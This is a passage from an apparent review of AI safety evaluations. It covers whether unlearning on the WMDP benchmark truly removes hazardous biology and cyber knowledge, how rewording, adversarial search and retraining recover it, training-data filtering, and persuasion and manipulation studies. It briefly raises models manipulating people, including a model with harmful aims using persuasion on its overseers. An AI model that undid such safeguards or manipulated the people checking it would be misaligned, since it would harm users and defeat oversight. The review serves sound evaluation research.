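*The WMDP Benchmark* looked at related MMLU subjects, but these are a small and fairly basic sample. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that few MMLU questions concern biology or computer science, and fewer still concern microbiology or cybersecurity. It introduces "boundary queries", expert-level questions that are close to WMDP's hazardous topics but safe to publish. These match the needs of a working virologist or security analyst much better. They also take a lot of work to write, and highly specialised experts spent a great deal of time checking the biology questions.

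Testing only with multiple choice can overstate how much general ability a model has kept. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, put open-ended questions to the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. For the first set, a language model wrote 1,000 harmless questions around keywords from the hazardous papers, and a filter removed any that those papers could help to answer, which left 105. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 10.

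| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Harmless questions near the hazard, average grade | 7.85 | 4.50 |
| Share of those questions with the lowest grade | 0% | 45.7% |

The general tests showed almost no loss of ability, but nearly half of the replies to the new questions were gibberish or close to it. The model couldn't even coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology.

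Ko and colleagues then trained another model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of the 75 questions they kept after removing near-duplicates, although the original model had answered them well. The search kept only questions that produced failures, so this figure shows that serious gaps exist but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. The 45.7% is a better guide, because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned model's replies, but it too applies only to questions close to the removed material.

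The gaps were difficult to repair. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues used LLMU to remove 50 harmful answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons, then trained the model on the harmless questions it now failed. One form of training fully repaired its replies to the questions near the hazard, but made 90% of its replies to the harmful requests harmful again. Another form brought back only 10% of the harmful replies, but a new search still found many other gaps.

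They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the removal from the start. The share of nearby questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2% in the second round, and fell to 27.6% in the third. The removal can therefore cause new damage elsewhere even when the retain set protects the examples it contains.

Real questions may also mix material that a model should keep with material it should lose. *BLUR* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for using forget and retain questions that have little in common, which makes unlearning look easier than it is. In its tests, methods that had seemed highly effective failed when a prompt simply combined one question of each kind. A security analyst's request could easily mix the two, since asking how to fix a flaw often involves describing how an attacker would use it.

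These tests still measure only how well a model answers questions. To find out whether unlearning harms legitimate work, evaluators would also need to compare the unlearned model with the original on tasks such as correcting a laboratory protocol, assessing a vaccine design, patching vulnerable code or recognising malware. BioTIER's harmless prompts could help if graders also checked whether the replies are correct.

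### A hazard score can fall too far

Retain tests can reveal excessive removal, and so can a hazard score that falls too low. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters checked 128 questions from WMDP's cybersecurity part and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. A perfectly selective method would not change the model's answers to those 20, so the score shouldn't fall all the way to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

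The paper applies this reasoning to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that scored 58% before unlearning. If the model kept 58% accuracy on the harmless 16% of questions and guessed at the other 84%, it would score

0.16 × 58% + 0.84 × 25% ≈ 30%.

A model with no hazardous knowledge would score about 37% if it knew the answers to all the harmless questions, which tend to be more basic. The paper's own method, LIRA, brought Gemma down to 37%. If Gemma didn't know every harmless answer, some hazardous knowledge remained.

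The same calculation gives a target of about 28% for Zephyr. RMU's 28.2% in cybersecurity is close to that target, and CUT's 24.9% is about three points below it, which weakly suggests that CUT also removed harmless knowledge. The estimate is rough because 128 questions are a small sample and other experts might judge some of them differently. Still, papers that treat 25% as the ideal may reward methods that remove too much.

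### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods can lower the hazard score while keeping MMLU high. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the activations while the model runs. Zephyr's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU score from 58.9% to 58.1%. After the correction for guessing, the model lost about nine tenths of the hazardous knowledge and 3% of the general knowledge. This result covers only cybersecurity. It also can't rule out the local damage that Ko and colleagues found, because the paper's WMDP comparison uses MMLU as the retain test.

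*SAUL* (2026) compares methods more fairly by tuning each one until the average WMDP score is close to 25%, which is chance. Zephyr scored 54.2% on MMLU with the paper's own method, 53.5% with one called Sharp Min-Max, and 41.4% with one designed to stop a model from relearning what it has lost. The untreated model scores 58% to 59% in other papers, so even the best method lost about four points. That is a bigger loss than RMU's in 2024, although RMU left WMDP scores a few points higher. The difference may come partly from forcing the WMDP score down to chance and partly from trying to make the removal harder to undo.

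*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) aims to limit the loss of general ability by changing the model only in directions that interfere little with retained knowledge. It reports lower average WMDP scores and higher MMLU scores than RMU and another common method, NPO, but still finds a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability.

How much general ability is lost depends on the retain texts as well as the method. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that WMDP's original forget and retain texts were hard to use, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. It used a language model to turn the texts into questions and answers, and its retain set was an equal mix of harmless questions and Wikipedia articles. This retain set gives a method examples that RMU lacked of the nearby knowledge it should protect.

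Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, argue that removal is often uneven because many methods lower the probability of particular answers without controlling what replaces them. In tests on invented author biographies, even the best earlier method they examined removed too little of some items and too much of others. Their alternative trains the model to recognise removed material and refuse to answer, which is more useful to a reader than gibberish. They report gains of 25% and 33% on two families of models, but these are averages over three benchmarks, so they don't show how much general knowledge a model loses at a given WMDP score.

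Most of this evidence comes from small models, and Zephyr-7B, the usual test case, dates from 2023. Yi-34B lost more on MMLU with both RMU and CUT than Zephyr did, but Mixtral lost about as much as Zephyr, so the results don't show a clear effect of size. No one appears to have published a comparable measurement for a leading model of 2026.

### Who should get the unaltered model?

Li and colleagues propose to deal with the remaining loss of ability through the restricted access described in the first section, where the public uses the unlearned model and vetted users get the original. OpenAI had already done something similar by letting selected testers use versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

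The case for having separate public and restricted versions of a model is strongest when removing hazardous knowledge also removes harmless knowledge. A model that is poor at virology but otherwise almost unchanged is a small inconvenience for most of the public, but it could be useless to a vaccine laboratory. With two versions, a developer can remove more from the public one without taking the same knowledge from everyone who needs it.

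But many people with good reasons to ask, such as students, doctors and volunteers who maintain widely used software, would probably remain outside the vetted group. There are many such people in cybersecurity, and Yi-34B's results suggest that they could lose most of a model's help. Developers therefore still need precise removal methods, and tests of retained ability that cover what these users need as well as the general knowledge in MMLU.

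A developer who publishes a model's weights can't reserve the original for vetted users in this way. If the published version is the unlearned one, every defender who relies on it is limited to the abilities that remain after the removal.

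## Has the knowledge gone, or only the benchmark score?

Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can try to recover the knowledge its developer tried to remove. Their chances depend on whether unlearning erased that knowledge or only stopped the model from using it on the test. A WMDP score near 25% is compatible with both, and the way researchers usually develop unlearning methods makes it easy to get a low score without erasing much.

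### How a method can fit its test

The forget set for biology includes papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. A method that suppresses the content of those papers can lower the score as much as removing knowledge of the whole field would, even if the model still knows related facts from other sources. Li and colleagues also chose CUT's settings based on the resulting WMDP and MMLU scores, and picking the best of many settings favours ones that happen to suit the public questions.

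Some later work trains on the test questions. *EvoMU* (2026) uses WMDP's 1,273 biology questions as the forget set and measures success by the fall in accuracy on the same questions. A model could do well by learning to avoid those particular answers while keeping the knowledge behind them. *EvoMU*'s forgetting score is one minus accuracy, so a model that got every question wrong would score perfectly, even though it would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them all.

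A method can also lower the score by disrupting a model's ability to answer in the four-option format. A model that can no longer connect its knowledge to a letter will score about 25%, yet might still explain the subject in a sentence. Format affects untreated models too. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found that JEV's cybersecurity accuracy fell by 4.7 points when they changed only how the request listed the options. When they rotated the options, JEV gave different answers to 37.4% of the cybersecurity questions and 10.6% of the biology questions, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. Roughly a quarter of this instability also appeared when they repeated identical requests.

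Thaker and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, that many unlearning benchmarks share properties that can make a method look like a bigger advance than it is.

### The evidence for real removal

Li and colleagues tested for overfitting with 122 biology questions they had withheld from WMDP as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after CUT. The method's effect was therefore not limited to the published questions, and its settings had not been overfitted to them.

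The withheld questions are not a fully independent check, because they came from the same project and have the same four-option format. A method that disrupts the format would lower both scores equally. The set is also so small, at 122 questions, that a model guessing at every one would score between about 17% and 33% in 19 runs out of 20. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that is only guessing from one that can still answer a tenth of the questions without guessing.

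The second piece of evidence comes from linear probes, which are trained here to predict the right answer from a model's activations, even if the model doesn't give it. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model still computes the answer but doesn't output it. But a linear probe detects only information stored in a simple form, and a few hundred questions is a small training set.

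Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer two questions it normally refused, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Two questions are too few to show how reliably unlearning resists this kind of search.

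Li and colleagues conclude from the probes that CUT does more than hide the information superficially. The probes and the withheld questions support this conclusion, but neither tests whether a small change to the question or the model would bring the knowledge back.

### Rewording the question

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested several unlearned models on WMDP's biology questions with altered prompts. One alteration raised the accuracy of a model treated with the ELM method to 57.3% without adding any biological information, so the knowledge was evidently still there. No other method showed a comparable gain, but the models treated with those methods also scored lower than the originals on a short version of MMLU. The altered prompts may have failed on them partly because they had become worse in general. For some models, the low WMDP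 score also depended on whether the researchers read the answer from the model's text or from its probabilities.

Two papers from August 2026 found similar weaknesses in the removal of ordinary facts. In one of them, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, unlearned models made many errors on the questions used in training but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. Forgetting also looked stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones, so a researcher could make the same method look better or worse by choosing the format.

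*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that take several steps of reasoning. To give a harmless example, a model might no longer name the capital of France but still say which river runs through that city. Five methods, including RMU, left more knowledge recoverable through multi-step questions than through direct ones on most of the models tested, although direct questions also recovered a substantial amount.

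Yang and colleagues' point about methods that only suppress particular answers would explain these results, since the knowledge behind the answers can survive. It applies less well to RMU and CUT, which change how a model processes whole passages of hazardous text. WMDP also covers a broad field rather than a list of separate facts, so the amount recovered in these two papers may not carry over.

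### What retraining brings back

Retraining is a harder test. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, a model would have to learn it again from texts that contain it. If unlearning had only blocked access, a little training, perhaps on unrelated text, might be enough to restore it. A useful measure is the share of the lost score that comes back:

share recovered = (*s*ᵣ − *s*ᵤ) / (*s*₀ − *s*ᵤ),

where *s*₀ is the score before unlearning, *s*ᵤ the score after it and *s*ᵣ the score after retraining. A model that went from 65% to 30% and then back to 58% would have recovered 28 of 35 points, or 80%.

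Li and colleagues found this weakness in their own method. After they applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was made from, further training restored its cybersecurity score. They describe the retraining texts as the harmless retain set in the main text but as the hazardous forget set in a caption. The difference matters because harmless texts could hardly have taught the model the missing answers. Either way, Li and colleagues accept that CUT doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

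Two other studies from 2024 tested retraining more thoroughly. Łucki and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* used runs of up to 3,000 updates, and Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* used runs of up to 1,570. *Deep Ignorance* cites both among the studies showing that retraining can undo existing safeguards within several hundred updates or fewer. It also cites Deeb and Roger's study among those in which training with no harmful purpose was enough to undo them.

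Retraining can still restore hazardous knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of four models by the same amount. The version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU started near chance on the hazardous questions and regained 27.8 percentage points. The original Zephyr scores about 40 points above chance on WMDP's biology questions and less than 20 above it on cybersecurity, so RMU had probably left most of the knowledge recoverable.

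A rise in the hazard score after retraining can have other causes. In the same tests, gradient ascent, which trains a model to give hazardous text a low probability, had damaged Zephyr so badly that it scored 26.3% on general knowledge. Retraining partly repaired the model, raising its hazard score by 16.5 points and its general knowledge score to 54.5%. An evaluator who measured only the hazard score would have mistaken the repair for the return of hidden knowledge.

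An unlearning method could also be mistaken for perfectly resistant to retraining when it had failed to remove anything. Models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing after retraining, because they had lost almost nothing.

### Right answers without the question

The cues in WMDP's answer options, described in the first section, complicate all of these tests. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, according to *Deep Ignorance*, and the three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%.

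Removing the 405 questions that all three models got right leaves 868 harder ones. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares used a different set of 811 questions under a similar name, WMDP-Bio-Robust, and describe it as a paraphrased version of the biology part. JEV scored 85.2% on the full 1,273 questions and 80.1% on the 811. Scores on the two subsets aren't interchangeable, so anyone who reports a "robust" WMDP score needs to give the number of questions.

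*Deep Ignorance* also uses a test in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers give it the question, calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers separately, and correct for answer length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, so random guessing would still score 25%. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

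Scores depend heavily on the choice of test, even for ordinary models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full biology part, 64.6% on the 868 harder questions and 46.3% without options. Corrected for guessing, these scores imply that it knew about 63%, 53% and 28% of the answers. The last figure probably understates the model's knowledge, since comparing the options can help someone remember a fact they know.

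Cues in the questions may also inflate scores after retraining. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to rewrite biology papers with false information, in the hope that training on them would make dangerous knowledge harder to learn. Instead, retraining on these papers often raised the hazard scores of models that had never seen the original material. Because false information shouldn't teach correct answers, the study tentatively suggests that training on text that sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting the cues.

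### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, is mainly about a different way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, removing the relevant documents before training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left one model's training data unfiltered. For the others, they searched for suspect documents using a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from WMDP's forget texts.

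The strong filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent suspect documents to a second classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

| Training data | All biology questions | 405 questions with cues | 868 harder questions |
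|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering roughly halved the model's margin over chance on the harder questions, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the test without options. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by only about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores.

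A filtered model that had seen little or no hazardous biology still scored about 40% on the full test, while Zephyr scored 29% after CUT and 31% after RMU. Zephyr is a stronger model in general and should be at least as good at using cues. Its lower scores suggest that unlearning made it bad at answering questions on the subject, including those it could have got right without dangerous knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, because the filters were imperfect and the models differ in other ways, but a score close to 25% looks more like disruption than ordinary ignorance.

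The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied after training. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes a model's activations on hazardous text and is meant to preserve them on other text.

| Test | Filtered models | Models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 868 harder questions | Below the unfiltered model | Lower still |
| Questions without options | About chance | Slightly higher |
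| Retraining on Wikipedia articles | No gain in hazardous knowledge | Knowledge returned quickly |
| Retraining on hazardous papers | Strong resistance for up to 10,000 updates | Gave way far sooner |
| A passage containing the answer | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |

Circuit breaking would have looked like the better method on the multiple-choice test alone. Only retraining showed that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place. The filtered models withstood 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand. The longest earlier test the paper lists had 3,000 updates.

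General ability hardly changed. The model with the weak filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, against the unfiltered model's 45.7%, and did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. The researchers also checked high-school and college biology separately, but they left virology out of their measures of harmless knowledge because it overlaps too much with WMDP. These results don't show whether filtering avoids the damage to introductory virology that RMU and CUT caused. Filtering may well cause it too, since roughly half of the documents that the keyword list flagged in the researchers' test sets were harmless.

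### What filtering doesn't settle

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. A user with a search tool could therefore fill many of the gaps in a model's knowledge, although that user could also read the papers directly. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models much worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defenses held up when someone both retrained the model and supplied a passage.

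Ten thousand updates is also not many in absolute terms. The researchers point out that anyone able to run 100 updates could probably run thousands. They think good training texts would be harder to obtain, since WMDP was expensive to make and actually dangerous material would take more expertise to write. Nobody knows how much the quality of such texts affects the result.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the findings apply to leading models. The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers stopped training once their models passed 50%. More capable models can infer more from general biology, so filtering that works on a small model may not prevent a large one from working out the answers. By August 2025, some leading developers had said they filtered their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none had explained precisely what they removed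 or how they tested the result.

Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. The researchers tested a smaller model from another project, whose developers had filtered toxic material out of the training data. It was only slightly more resistant to retraining than an unfiltered model, and more vulnerable to some prompts.

### Testing a claim of removal

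A developer who claims to have removed hazardous knowledge should first test the model on withheld questions, preferably written by people who did not help develop the method and based on papers outside the forget set. Overlap with the forget set is hard to judge. *SHRED* (2026) looked for words of at least seven letters that WMDP's correct answers share with the forget texts. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, but many of the matches were coincidences, so evaluators would have to compare facts instead of keywords. They would also need about 600 questions, nearly five times as many as Li and colleagues withheld, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that scores 30% from one that guesses.

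Evaluators should then test the same knowledge in different formats, including reworded questions, multi-step questions, written answers and questions without answer options. If a score is near chance in one format and well above it in another, the method has changed how the model answers more than what it knows. Evaluators also need to test the untreated model in every format, because some formats are harder than others.

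Retraining needs a control, since training on hazardous papers can teach a model something new. A filtered model of the same design shows how quickly a model learns the material when it starts without it. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model from 30% to 58% on the harder questions, and the same retraining raises a filtered model from 30% to 36%. About 22 of the 28 points then probably came from knowledge the unlearned model still had. *Deep Ignorance* released its models, so others can make this comparison, though only at a small scale.

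Evaluators also have to test adjacent knowledge, such as introductory virology, separately from general knowledge, as *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* does by splitting MMLU in two. They should run both tests before and after retraining. If both scores rise along with the hazard score, retraining has probably repaired general damage, but if only the hazard score rises, the model probably still had the knowledge.

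Retraining is the decisive test for a model whose weights are published. Reworded questions and other prompts are the more realistic threat when a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers retrain it. Li and colleagues recommended unlearning for models that stay on a company's servers, and the later retraining results give no reason to rely on RMU or CUT for models with published weights.

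## Is greater persuasive skill a greater risk?

The argument for removing detailed knowledge of biological weapons from a model is that few people have a good use for it. Persuasive skill has many good uses, such as helping a charity or a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking, though it also helps swindlers. A higher persuasion score shows that a model is better at changing people's minds, which may or may not make it more dangerous.

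### How evaluators measure persuasion

The basic measure is a change of opinion. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a model that has instructions to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect, in percentage points, is

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

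If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. That could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50.

| Measure | What a higher score means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion against a control group | The model moves people further towards its assigned position | Whether the position is right and how long the change lasts |
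| Comparison with human persuaders | The model persuades better than people an organisation could hire | Whether the people worked under fair conditions |
| Money donated | The model gets people to act at some cost to themselves | Whether they would do the same for larger sums |
| Games in which one model tries to make another act, for example to hand over pretend money | The model is better at steering that particular opponent | Whether it could steer a person |

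Games between models are cheap to run and put nobody at risk, but the score depends partly on the opponent, because the same persuader scores higher against a gullible model than a wary one.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant discussed a British policy question, such as whether to keep the monarchy, with either a person or a leading AI model, and wasn't told which. The control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

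The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later tried again, after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
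|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

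The rules of the chat may also have held people back, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. People speak faster than they type, so the AI's lead might shrink in spoken conversation, which the experiments didn't test. But for judging the risk from online chat, the unrestricted result is the relevant one. A propagandist would have little reason to slow a model down, except perhaps to make it pass for a person. (Participants did find the slower AI more human.)

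The fourth experiment measured donations. Its 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from zero to 12.8 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is better established, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

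Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically four to ten months after their conversations. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This is some reassurance about campaigns to change a country's politics, which need lasting effects. But a fraudster needs to persuade someone for only a few minutes, and persuading someone the day before an election may be enough to affect their vote.

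### What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to the truth

Some of the same researchers had already studied what makes some models more persuasive than others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models talked to 76,977 people in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues.

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same chat training, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.8 points. Among models that developers had trained in their own ways, persuasiveness was not reliably related to size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. Training computation predicted WMDP scores well in 2024, but it seems to be a poor predictor of persuasiveness among finished commercial models. However, the 2025 study included only a handful of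 them.

Training for persuasion made a large difference to open models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a listener's opinion most, and used that reply each time. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A company that restricts its own best persuader can't thereby prevent others from building a strong one.

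Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people worry AI will do, added only 0.4 points on average. Telling a model to give facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.

These claims were often wrong. An automated checker, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims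 per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The inaccuracies may instead be a side effect of producing many claims quickly. If so, developers might be able to improve accuracy without losing persuasiveness, and persuasion scores should be reported with accuracy scores. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so one model could leave listeners better informed than another that is equally persuasive.

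### The same skill in both directions

Research on conspiracy theories shows why a higher persuasion score can be good or bad. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found that conversations with AI can durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues, which found that AI can effectively persuade people to believe such theories.

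Suppose that a model moves listeners *t* points towards a true claim when it argues for one, and *f* points towards a false claim when it argues for one. If a share *q* of its persuasive conversations support true claims, the average movement towards the truth is

*qt* − (1 − *q*)*f*.

With *t* and *f* both equal to 10, the result is +4 points if 70% of the conversations support true claims and −4 points if 30% do. Doubling the model's skill doubles these to +8 and −8. An ordinary persuasion test measures the skill but not *q*, which depends on who uses the model and for what.

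The truth may also be easier to argue for. If *t* were 12 and *f* were 8, the average listener would move towards the truth whenever more than 40% of conversations supported true claims. The gap between *t* and *f* would therefore be more informative about risk than their average. To measure the gap, evaluators would have to test the same model on true and false claims with the same kind of participants.

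Even this calculation doesn't account for what people would otherwise have heard. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so an AI that is sometimes wrong could still improve on what it replaces. And many political positions, such as the view that Britain should keep its monarchy, are neither true nor false. Facts are relevant to them but don't settle them, so some persuasion is neither correction nor deception.

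Consent matters too. Someone who asks a model for the best case against their own opinion has invited the argument, unlike someone who thinks they are chatting with a neighbour, even if both change their opinion by the same amount. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in research. Requiring labels on AI-generated messages would let people know that an AI wrote them, but it might not make the messages less effective, since earlier research has not found that labels reduce their impact.

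A higher score is a clearer sign of greater risk for detailed weapons knowledge than for persuasion. WMDP could favour knowledge with mainly offensive uses, but it is hard to see how a persuasion benchmark could do the same, because clear explanations and well-chosen facts help an honest adviser as much as a fraudster. A developer who tried to remove persuasive ability would probably also make the model worse at teaching and giving advice. Cyber skill lies somewhere in between, since defenders and attackers share it.

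Persuasion tests come closer to real harm than WMDP because they measure changes in people. The remaining gap is mostly about reach. Researchers paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign might struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot for that long.

A high persuasion score is best read as a measure of how much influence a model gives to whoever directs it. That is a reason for concern even when it is unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad, because cheap influence could favour the few companies and governments that control the best models. It could also help small charities and people who can't afford a lawyer. The danger is clearer if the model itself has harmful aims, since it could then use its skill on the people responsible for checking it.

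### Ability and willingness

The experiments above measured what models can do when told to persuade, which is separate from whether they would try to manipulate people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies measured both efficacy, which is how far a model changes what people believe or do, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics.

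*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes studies in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a condition without AI, a model with explicit instructions to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. Some participants made simulated investments and others chose between dietary supplements. The paper also describes adding real stakes to the tests so that they would capture behaviour as well as opinion. The models used manipulative tactics most when told to, and were least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a score from political conversations may be a poor guide to financial fraud.

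A higher score more clearly means greater risk when it measures propensity (how often a model manipulates) than when it measures efficacy (how well it does so). If a model uses manipulative tactics without being asked, a higher rate is worse, and if it uses them on request, the rate shows how readily it helps a manipulator. A less skilled model can be more dangerous if it manipulates more often. Suppose one model shifts opinion by 12 points when it manipulates but does so in 1% of conversations, while another shifts it by 6 points and does so in 10%. Averaged over all conversations, the second model's manipulation shifts opinion five times as much.

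The result still depends on which tactics count as manipulative. King contrasts manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people act in their own interest. The most persuasive models in the 2025 study fit neither description well, because they relied on what looked like facts and evidence, but many of their claims were false. An evaluator who counted only appeals to fear or guilt would miss these false claims.

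### How developers and regulators treat manipulation

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protections. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reduced the list to three risks and dropped persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

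The new criteria probably explain the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, they require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The experiments show that persuasion is measurable, but it fits the last criterion less well, since harm to public opinion usually builds up slowly and people can change their minds again.

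Fortune (2025) reported that some critics drew attention to the removal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, objects to it and says the general approach of defending only against threats that someone can spell out in detail is "doomed". Regulating how persuasion is used, instead of how skilled a model is at it, suits an ability with so many good uses, but it means that no persuasion score, however high, triggers stronger protections under the 2025 framework.

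Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold but labels it "exploratory". A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A large effect on opinion is therefore not enough. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't tell whether an effect of 14 points would count as substantial.

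Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach this threshold as for those that reach its biological and cyber thresholds. It argues against costlier measures because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. That argument is weaker for fraud, because the victim may lose the money within an hour.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice requires companies that follow it to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The experts who chaired its drafting describe the code as one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their legal duties. Emmerson and colleagues' Systemic Risk Index defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition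 includes purpose and target as well as skill, so a persuasion score is only part of the evidence.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomes the code's references to manipulation and democratic processes but finds them too vague, especially about elections and civic participation. Each company is therefore left to decide which audiences and kinds of influence to test.

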